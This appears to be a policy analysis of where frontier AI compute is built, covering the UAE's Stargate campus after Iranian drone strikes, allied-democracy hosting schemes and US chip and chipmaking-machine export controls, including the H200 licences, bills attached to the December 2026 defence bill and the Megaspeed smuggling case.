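The UAE plans to build a five-gigawatt data centre campus near Abu Dhabi. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE gets Nvidia chips and other American technology under the deal behind the project. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The deal therefore pays for compute in both countries. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national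 security adviser, leads the Abu Dhabi project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion.

Accounts of the Abu Dhabi campus's progress conflict, and most come from people with a stake in it. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that the first advanced chips had arrived and that 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", as Khaleej Times reported in *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A month later, officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year.

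According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive at Khazna, the company building the data centres, said in August that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about twelve months of the announcement. At the end of October, The National still gave 200 megawatts as the target for 2026, but said progress on the first phase was unclear. If that capacity opens in December, it will have taken about 19 months, roughly what the Carnegie model predicts. It will be 4 per cent of the planned campus, and the later phases are still only plans.

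By then the war with Iran had changed the plan. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business: two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports structural damage, power interruptions and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations. In April Iran's armed forces issued a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

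Sources told Reuters that the UAE would now probably split the campus into a network of sites across the country, though G42 says work is going as planned. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, which relays the Reuters report, adds that the present site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and that officials are considering missile interceptors, electronic jamming and data halls inside mountains.

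Dispersal makes the sites harder to destroy, but each one needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Large training runs, the work that matters most for the frontier, also run best with their chips close together, so a scattered campus would be worse at them. Insurance adds to the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. Their own war scenarios assume annual premiums of only 0.5 or 1 per cent of capital spending, so they may understate the UAE's costs if prices stay that high.

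Even in peacetime, the Gulf could take only part of the American buildout. The full five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, by The National's calculation. A solar and battery project due in 2027 and a new gas plant will each supply about one gigawatt, so they could cover two of the five gigawatts. The Gulf countries together generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States.

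Brookings lists four risks of building frontier data centres abroad. Spies, criminals or insiders could steal what is inside, especially the model weights, or sabotage it. Local law could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates, even in friendly countries. The host could gain leverage over the United States, because moving a large data centre is slow and expensive. An enemy could also attack the building, as Iran has done.

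Building data centres in the United States removes the problem of foreign law and most of the dependence on host countries, and it puts the facilities much further from Iranian drones. It does less to prevent theft, since hackers and disloyal employees are a threat there too. Brookings wants the United States to decide which work can go to which country, and on what conditions, rather than refuse all foreign hosting.

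### Work that can be far from its users

Training is the easiest work to move because no customer is waiting for it. Users in London won't notice whether a model was trained in Wyoming or Abu Dhabi. Inference for customers is more sensitive to distance, since each request has to travel to the data centre and back. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this delay, called latency, makes little difference to most uses of AI today but may become important for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Some countries' privacy and data laws also require companies to process certain data locally.

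The most sensitive work is therefore also the easiest to keep in the United States. Brookings also counts developers' inference for their own research as frontier work, and most of that can run far from customers too. A government could require companies to keep training and research at home while letting them serve foreign customers from data centres abroad.

Such a rule would have two weaknesses. Running a model in Abu Dhabi requires a copy of its weights there, which would move some of the risk of theft abroad. Compute is also largely interchangeable, so if a Gulf data centre served a developer's foreign customers, it would free chips in the United States for training. That could speed up frontier development about as much as training models in the Gulf would, though the development would stay in the United States.

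Nobody knows how much of the industry's compute the rule would cover. Brookings cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. It also cites a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that finds the trend unclear, because developers may respond to higher demand by training larger models.

### Moratoria: slower AI or AI elsewhere?

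A Gallup poll reported by tdefender found that seven in ten Americans oppose building a data centre in their area, citing noise, pollution, water and the cost of living. Mondaq counts more than 300 data-centre bills in over 30 states in 2026, and moratorium bills in more than ten. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Some counties already have moratoria. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed an indefinite freeze on data centres above 20 megawatts, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect.

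Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in the Washington Examiner (*America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, 2026) that a moratorium would pause only American AI. He predicts that Chinese provinces such as Guizhou would gladly take every megawatt that Texas and Virginia turned down, and points to China's generating capacity, which grew 15.5 per cent in the year to March 2026. But chips, not electricity, limit China's buildout. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that China already has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Data centres turned down in the United States would therefore move to China only if the United States also sold it the chips.

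His argument is stronger if the work goes elsewhere. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay puts the United States behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and companies with no site at home would presumably look there first. Finland and Canada are in the coalition, so building there would lower America's share but not the coalition's.

There is also some evidence that opposition slows construction. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed over two years, according to Leamer. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to tdefender. These sums are large compared with the roughly $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend on compute clusters in all of 2026. But they include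 delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, and a developer that one county turns away may build in another.

The industry doesn't seem to have left the country so far. Epoch's data, quoted earlier, show the American share of new AI compute rising to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, even as local opposition grew. Developers have responded by choosing friendly states, often far from big cities, so a moratorium in one state mostly moves projects to other states. Maine's moratorium would have changed little, but a pause in Texas would have a much larger effect, because the two-year American average depends largely on places like Texas, and projects that left would face slower grid connections almost anywhere else.

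A national freeze would close off these escapes. In the hypothetical world used earlier, the coalition has 96 of 120 units of compute. Suppose an American freeze stops six of the coalition's units, and American firms use any they rebuild abroad.

| What happens to the six units | Coalition's share, by location | Compute available to coalition firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds them | 78.9% | down 6.3% |
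| Half go to the Gulf | 76.9% | down 3.1% |
| All go to the Gulf | 75.0% | unchanged |
| All go to Canada | 80.0% | unchanged |

So Leamer and the supporters of a freeze could each be right at different times. In the first year or two, firms could build little of the blocked capacity abroad, because turbines and transformers are scarce everywhere and new sites take about two years or more to open. During that time, the freeze would mainly slow AI. The longer it lasted, the more of that capacity firms would build in other countries, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill sets no end date.

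## Building in allied democracies

Companies could also build frontier data centres in other democracies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, whose Carnegie paper supplied the cost model in the previous section, propose a loose network of democracies that would together host AI compute without a treaty or a common institution. It would start from a low base. By the paper's count, Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres have less computing power combined than one Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large concentrations of operating AI chips.

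### Geography, politics, power and capital

The paper argues that the United States will run short of sites, electricity and public goodwill, and that allies can help. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Spreading the machines across several countries also makes one attack or disaster less likely to stop them all.

One political argument for building in several countries is that companies could hedge against a ban in any one place, which is a real benefit. Another is that opposition to data centres would soften if no country felt it was carrying the whole burden, but this is a guess about voters. People who object to a noisy data centre near their home may not care how many others are built abroad.

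China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Adding America's main allies greatly narrows the gap, and adding India puts the democracies well ahead. But homes and factories already use most of that electricity, and China is currently short of chips, not power. The difference in electricity generation will matter more if China learns to make enough chips of its own.

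Capital looks like the weakest of the four grounds for now, because the paper's own financial model assumes that big technology companies pay for data centres out of their cash flow. Allied money would matter more if spending outgrew that cash. Europe's listed companies are worth about $18 trillion, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. The Gulf would be the obvious alternative, and an Emirati fund already backs a data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion in partnership with France.

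### A shift in relative progress?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues hope to shift the balance towards democracies without speeding up the whole buildout. Whether they can depends on what would have happened to an allied data centre's chips if nobody had built the data centre.

The claim holds if the chips would otherwise have gone to the Gulf. In that case, a new site in Finland raises the coalition's share without giving any developer extra compute, like the relocated units in the earlier worked example. If the chips would have gone to Texas, the coalition's share doesn't change. If they would have sat idle for lack of electricity, the Finnish site acts like the subsidy in that example, raising the share only a fifth as much as relocation does and making AI advance faster.

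The Gulf has few projects to divert. The whole Abu Dhabi campus, if completed, would use about a twentieth of the power that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use worldwide by 2030. Saudi Arabia has plans too, but limited electricity constrains the whole region. Once allies had attracted the Gulf's projects, any further sites they built would either displace US projects or add to the worldwide total.

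This is awkward for the paper's argument, because the coalition is most useful when it also adds most to the pace of AI development. The United States doesn't need allied sites if it can find enough power and willing towns at home. If it can't, many allied sites will house compute that would otherwise have had to wait, and so will speed AI up.

But the individual recommendations would have different effects. Tax incentives for makers of transformers and turbines would let everyone build more. As in the United States, the effect of faster permits depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer. Export rules that give coalition members easier access to American chips come closest to the stated aim, because they change who gets the chips without increasing the supply. The Biden administration wrote such a rule on its own, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather negotiate one with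 allies. To shift the balance without speeding up the buildout, Washington would have to refuse the Gulf roughly a gigawatt of chips for each extra gigawatt it allows Finland.

### National fast tracks

Britain has announced AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get cheaper electricity, faster planning decisions and earlier grid connections. The government hopes to bring connections forward by up to five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical British project takes 34 months, ten months longer than an American one, and that grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. They support the faster connections but think cheap electricity is a waste of public money, because any data centre that can open earns enough to pay for its power.

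France has identified twelve sites that already have land permits, and four more, near power stations, that could connect to the grid almost immediately. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden offer a mix of lightly taxed electricity, fast permits and investment in the grid. Finland processes permits at the same time, and its wind farms produce spare electricity, although it sometimes lacks the power lines to deliver it.

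Sites with spare electricity attract developers and are also the most likely to add to the world's compute. A site that relies on gas turbines adds less, because it mostly uses turbines that would otherwise have gone to another project.

### Pax Silica

The US government has two main programmes for working with partners on AI, and neither is limited to democracies. Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals to chips. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026) quotes an Emirati minister who expected membership to speed up American approval of his country's investments.

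The EU, Germany and Greece joined Pax Silica in June, when the group was still based on declarations of principle, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). More practical measures have since been planned or launched. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes a planned "Pax Pass", which would give members' AI-related cargo pre-approved, faster handling through Panama. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

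On 15 November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists Qatar and the UAE among the signatories, but no EU country.

Pax Silica treats Abu Dhabi and Helsinki as equal partners, so it gives companies no reason to choose Helsinki. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a good first step, but suspect its plans for data centres are largely about the Gulf. So far its effect on the coalition's share is probably close to zero. It might speed up construction slightly for all members by making shipping smoother.

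### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote American AI abroad. The administration now calls it the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Each group offers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American diplomats will show the packages to foreign buyers, and the sellers get faster export-licence reviews and priority for federal finance.

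Being selected does not give a group a contract. The field is also narrower than the number of groups suggests, since the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts only 19 lead companies among the 33 groups.

The programme is mainly meant to win customers away from Chinese suppliers. Applicants have a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose Chinese technology, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends prioritising countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and advises against subsidising sales to the EU, where American companies are already strong. Sending chips to Egypt instead of an allied country reduces the share of chips located in the coalition, even if an American company keeps control of them.

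The programme may have little effect on either the share of frontier AI development in the United States and allied democracies or its pace. IFP calculates that the two federal agencies likely to finance the programme have about $305 billion to spend over six years, on energy and transport as well as AI. America's largest cloud companies expected to invest more than twice that in AI in 2026 alone. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway, which would affect neither.

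### Compute for access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a more direct bargain in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An ally would host data centres that a frontier developer needs for inference. In return, the developer would guarantee customers there the same models on the same day as American customers. Leicht calls this compute-for-access, and hopes the technology companies would pay for the buildings.

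The developer would get more capacity to serve its customers and would depend less on a single country, where voters or a hostile government might turn against it. The ally would get its guarantee and an advocate in Washington, because a company with a gigawatt of inference running in Britain has a reason to fight any American rule that would make it break its contract there.

No such deal exists yet. Leicht thinks the UAE lacked the leverage to ask for guaranteed access, because getting the chips at all was already contentious. Stargate Norway, a data-centre project, had the beginnings of such a deal, but OpenAI has partly withdrawn and Microsoft has taken over the project. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States also included data centres, but American negotiators brought food standards into the talks, and OpenAI withdrew from its part, citing energy prices and copyright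 law.

Long build times are another obstacle. Leicht thinks an ally would have to deliver about a gigawatt within one to two years. According to the Carnegie estimates, most of the countries studied take two to three years to open even a first phase, while South Korea takes 40 months and Germany 42.

The interviewer, Tom Reed, objects that a developer could do nothing if the US government cut off access in an emergency, when an ally might need it most. Leicht largely accepts this. He sees the bargain as insurance against American firms getting better AI than everyone else in ordinary times. For models too dangerous to sell openly, he thinks allies would also have to meet American security standards, including checks on companies' ties to China.

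Compute-for-access deals, in which allies provide compute in return for access to AI, would raise the coalition's share of compute if the data centres would otherwise have gone to the Gulf. Like any foreign site for inference, these data centres would probably also speed up frontier AI development by freeing American chips for training.

### What allies stand to lose

The food-standards dispute gives allies another reason to fear depending on American AI, because Washington could use their access to it as leverage in arguments about trade or defence.

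Hosting data centres gives a country only partial control over them if an American company runs the cloud service. IFP recommends that American companies run the cloud services they export, especially in countries that are not close allies, because the operator can then see who is using the chips and revoke access. It also counts "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" as a commercial advantage, but a foreign government might refuse the service because of that dependence. IFP suggests addressing such concerns by putting data centres inside the customer's country and using confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects data during processing. These measures may keep the operator from reading a government's files, but they don't stop it from switching off the service.

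Host countries would have some power too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country with even a few per cent of the world's compute could do real damage by threatening to take it offline. But a host would gradually lose that power unless it kept receiving new chips. Their model assumes that operators replace chips every four years, and an ally that had carried out such a threat could hardly count on the next delivery.

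### A joint project without the United States

Some researchers conclude that allies need a frontier developer of their own. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" build one together. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries that can't afford a frontier model alone could share one. The project would have a few central facilities and managers who could act without every member's agreement. Members would contribute money, machines, data or staff in return for rights to the models. Responsible development would be one of the project's goals, partly to attract researchers who are uneasy about the big companies.

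The blueprint points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California long ago, so it is weak evidence of how many would return home.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion, though they warn that the method is unreliable. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a serious attempt would need about $500 billion over four years, and at least $100 billion more if it started six months later. The estimates are not directly comparable, because Abecassis and colleagues leave out repeated runs, failed experiments and salaries. They hope to spend less than the leaders by choosing better methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company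 Mistral did, but they acknowledge that those companies' models remained below the frontier.

The project would also depend on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues assume in their notes that it could keep buying American chips. Leicht estimates it would need roughly three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, more computing power than the five American-owned developers used together at the end of 2025. Washington could block the sale, and it could also cut off the American coding agents that AI researchers now rely on. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen, and would try compute-for-access first.

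If the project did go ahead, the coalition's share might hardly change. The project's members would be allied democracies, so chips they bought in place of American companies would stay inside the coalition, and only America's part of the share would shrink. In the hypothetical world of 120 units, a project that took six units from American developers would set them back by about two weeks at current growth rates. The project would start well behind those developers, so the frontier would slow slightly at first. But if its orders led manufacturers to make more chips, it would act like a subsidy, slightly raising the coalition's share and speeding up the buildout.

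A successful project would add another competitor. In the racing model described earlier, an extra team usually makes disaster more likely, but Abecassis and colleagues hope a responsible project would push the others to compete on safety. The blueprint leaves open whether the project would publish its models. Leicht warns that if the project followed four months behind the leaders and released everything, American companies would have only four months to earn back each model's cost and prepare defences before criminals had the same capabilities. Lower profits might slow those companies' investment, but a shorter lead would also leave them less time for safety work.

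The project's best way to get chips could also do the most harm to the coalition's share. The Netherlands makes machines that chip factories cannot do without, and Leicht suggests that members could threaten to limit the supply of these machines or, in the extreme case, to sell some to China. If they did sell them to China, it would be better able to make the chips it now lacks, and the coalition could easily lose more share than the project had added.

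## Denying chips and chipmaking machines to China

China's AI companies are short of chips largely because the United States restricts sales of the best ones. These controls raise the coalition's share by holding back a rival instead of building more at home. As the earlier worked example showed, keeping a chip from China raises that share roughly four times as much as adding one at home. Whether the controls also speed up AI progress depends on what happens to the chips China doesn't get.

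### From the first ban to the H200 licences

US officials introduced the controls in October 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China and to stop Chinese factories from making their own. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, they then spent more than two years closing loopholes. The first round banned Nvidia's H100, but Chinese companies could still buy the H800 until a second round banned it in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

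President Trump later loosened the rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Under the rules for these sales, the seller must show that the export won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

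Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. These figures come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon lists both as companies linked to the Chinese military. The records list these orders as "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China, so the licences may have added little to China's compute so far.

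Delivering every approved H200 would have roughly doubled the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. They then held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, which would be about 0.9 million H100 equivalents based on Stanford HAI's world total. An H200 has about as much raw computing power as an H100, with more memory.

### What Congress agreed in December 2026

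On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved the plan, and only Scott's consent was still needed, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. Before the bills could become law, Congress still had to release the final text and pass it, and the president had to sign it.

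The export-control measures proposed for the defence bill have a good chance of passing. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. He gave that figure before news of Scott's decision, so it may now be too low. The administration has helped draft the measures but had not endorsed them when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* appeared in November.

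According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The length of the ban has varied. *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (Axios, 2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a two-year ban by 42 votes to 2 in January. Lau and colleagues describe the version that lawmakers circulated in November as a permanent ban. Mast's June draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), contains both a permanent and a temporary ban, which may partly explain why accounts differ.

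The June draft is the most detailed guide to how such a law could work, though the December text may differ. It sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The permanent ban would apply to existing chips that score 21,000 or more. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the limit would be 4,800, and lower still for dense designs. Nvidia would therefore have much less room to design weaker chips for China like the H20.

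The draft would also cancel existing licences for Chinese companies and refuse all new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, officials could license weaker chips if they gave Congress 30 days' notice. Congress could block a sale only through a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so Congress would often need a two-thirds majority.

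Before each sale, officials would have to certify that it wouldn't reduce the supply of chips or high-bandwidth memory to Americans and wouldn't harm America's lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power. The second test comes close to writing the share effect into law. None of the certifications concerns how fast AI advances.

**The Chip Security Act** would address enforcement by directing the Commerce Department to require a location tracker, or some way of monitoring the owner's inventory, for exported advanced AI chips. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

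An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might be impossible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where Nvidia's chips are.

**The MATCH Act** would restrict the machines, parts and repairs that Chinese chip factories buy from the United States and its allies.

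### Where a denied chip goes

Suppose the United States keeps *D* units of compute from China, that buyers in the coalition get a fraction *r* of them, and that manufacturers never make the rest. If the coalition already has *C* units out of a world total of *W*, then

coalition's share = (*C* + *rD*) / (*W* − (1 − *r*)*D*).

The coalition's own compute grows by *rD*. The value of *r* determines almost all of denial's effect on pace but barely changes its effect on the coalition's share. In the earlier worked example, *r* was 0 when nobody made the three denied units, and the coalition's share rose to 82.1 per cent while the compute available to its firms did not change. When coalition firms bought all three units, *r* was 1, the share rose to 82.5 per cent and the firms' compute rose by 3.1 per cent.

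Shortages of parts raise *r*. An AI chip needs a processor (usually from TSMC), several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins them. If any of these is scarce, a cancelled Chinese order frees some of it for another customer, even one who wants a different chip. An American developer might turn down an H200 but buy a newer chip made with the memory and packaging that the H200 would have used.

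American rules treat these parts as scarce. The January rule protects production capacity for American customers, and the June draft names high-bandwidth memory. The high rental prices in the Carnegie cost model also suggest that buyers want more chips than they can get. Nvidia may have stopped shipping H200s because it could sell the same capacity elsewhere, though political pressure could also explain the decision.

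The Commerce Department's approval of 879,000 chips under the January rule is some evidence against a severe shortage. To approve them, the department had to accept that making them would not reduce the supply to American customers. The evidence is weaker if officials applied the rule loosely.

The American electricity shortage lowers *r* in practice. China has enough power for any chips it can get, as the Carnegie paper found, whereas some American sites wait years for a grid connection. A chip that goes to Virginia instead of Guizhou may sit in a warehouse at first, and until it is switched on, the ban reduces the compute in use worldwide. In late 2026, it was probably true both that manufacturers could sell almost any chip that China didn't get and that American buyers could not switch all of them on at once.

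Supply can also expand, because manufacturers plan new factories around the orders they expect. Chinese buyers asked for 3.4 million chips in six months, equal to a fifth of Stanford HAI's estimate of all the AI compute in the world. Some probably asked for more than they needed, as data-centre developers do when they apply for power. But manufacturers would build more capacity if they could count on even half of that demand, and a lasting ban removes that incentive. The ban can therefore speed up American developers in its first year but slow the growth of world compute later.

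The licensed H200s indicate the size of the effect. If all 879,000 had gone to the five leading American-owned developers, they would have had about 15 per cent more compute than they used at the end of 2025, or about a month's growth at current rates. If the chips had spread through the industry in line with present holdings, the five would have got about a third of them, or eleven days' growth. In either case, the coalition's share would have been four or five percentage points higher than if the chips had gone to China. That is a large gain in share for a small speedup, and the result would be better still if manufacturers had never made the chips.

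### First call for American buyers

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted the GAIN AI Act of 2025 to give American companies the first chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia and others could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the bill, with support from the White House, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks, who said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, asked why Huang now seemed to support it. Huang replied that he did not know its details.

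Under a first-call rule, China loses a chip only when an American buyer takes it, so *r* is always 1. When chips are plentiful, an outright ban makes the manufacturer lose the sale and produce fewer chips, which a first-call rule can never do. A first-call rule increases the coalition's share only by giving American developers more compute, so it is the worst design for anyone who wants to concentrate AI development without speeding it up. The same feature is an advantage for anyone who wants American companies to grow as fast as possible.

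Banks's newer proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, replaces first call with a ban on the best chips. The two would have much the same effect while chips are scarce, but would differ in a glut. The June draft still allows officials to license weaker chips, though, and its test on American supply partly restores first call for those chips.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

The most advanced factories print circuits onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the controls have cut China off from chips made this way. Chinese factories use older machines, which work with deep ultraviolet light, and print the finest layers in several passes. TSMC and Samsung once did the same, so the method works, but each extra pass adds a chance of spoiling the chip. Rhodium Group cites press reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, raised the yield (the proportion of chips that work)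 on its line for Huawei's AI chips from 20 to 40 per cent in a year. That increase could double the line's output of working chips without any new machines.

The argument over machines is therefore also about servicing them. In 2022 the United States made its toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. Dutch and Japanese companies had to withdraw only staff with American passports. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted spare parts and upgrades, but in early 2025 they still refused to restrict servicing.

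The MATCH Act is meant to end that difference. The Senate text, as introduced, calls for allied governments to refuse licences for both equipment and servicing at certain Chinese factories. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC as the companies whose factories would all be covered. Allies would have 150 days to act. After that, Washington would impose the controls itself through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. It claims authority under that rule over foreign goods that depend on American technology, which include machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the United States could fine companies that disobeyed, seize their assets or cut them off from American technology.

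Negotiators have since softened the servicing rule, so that companies could maintain restricted machines in China with American permission. The rule's effect would then depend on how many permits the Commerce Department issued, which can vary a lot from one year to the next, as the H200 licences show.

Machine controls have a clear advantage over chip controls in their effect on pace. If SMIC can't buy a lithography machine, China makes fewer chips in later years, but American developers don't get the missing ones, so *r* is close to zero. It may not be exactly zero, because ASML could sell the machine to a chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea instead. But that sale would add to American compute only if the chipmaker lacked that kind of machine and used it to make AI chips, and even then only after some time.

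The government restricts high-bandwidth memory for the same purpose, but this control works more like one on finished chips. Huawei's AI processors depended entirely on memory from South Korea when Rhodium Group wrote. Nvidia's chips also need high-bandwidth memory, so memory that Huawei can't buy may well end up in American data centres.

Machine controls are also slow to work. Machines already in China keep running, and factories can stock up before a deadline. Huawei stockpiled memory because the press reported the coming restrictions six months before they took effect. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) dates from March. If the bill becomes law in December and keeps its 150-day deadline, the new controls will take effect in May 2027, and Chinese factories will have had more than a year to prepare.

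Allies would bear much of the cost. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Threatening unilateral controls would also confirm the fear, described in the previous section, that Washington uses allies' dependence on American technology against them. That matters because the coalition's control of chipmaking depends on Dutch and Japanese companies as much as on American ones.

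### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smuggling weakens all these controls. Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Officials licensed 879,000 chips, which is in the middle of Epoch AI's range, given earlier, for the number smuggled through 2025. Catching smugglers may therefore matter about as much as deciding whether to sell H200s.

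The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that American officials suspect of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on an internal list of banned customers in June 2025. In November 2025 Huang told an interviewer that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. He told senators that Nvidia did not believe at the time that Megaspeed had diverted any.

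The government also moved slowly. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, write that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had followed proper procedure. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, only on 23 November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

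By then the case had become a scandal. In October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang was working for China, which Beijing denies. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, on a "developing consensus" in Congress about limiting chip exports. All three bills were already in the Senate's version of the defence bill, and the AI Overwatch Act had been there since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The scandal made the bills much harder to remove.

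Tracking would help with cases like Megaspeed, in which a company buys chips legally in one country and the chips then go missing, because inspectors with location records wouldn't need an informant. But a smuggler can switch off a chip's reporting, and then the government would learn only that the chip had disappeared, not where it went. Tracking also wouldn't address the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably already in China, or Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad. A separate rule of November 2026 partly addresses the renting.

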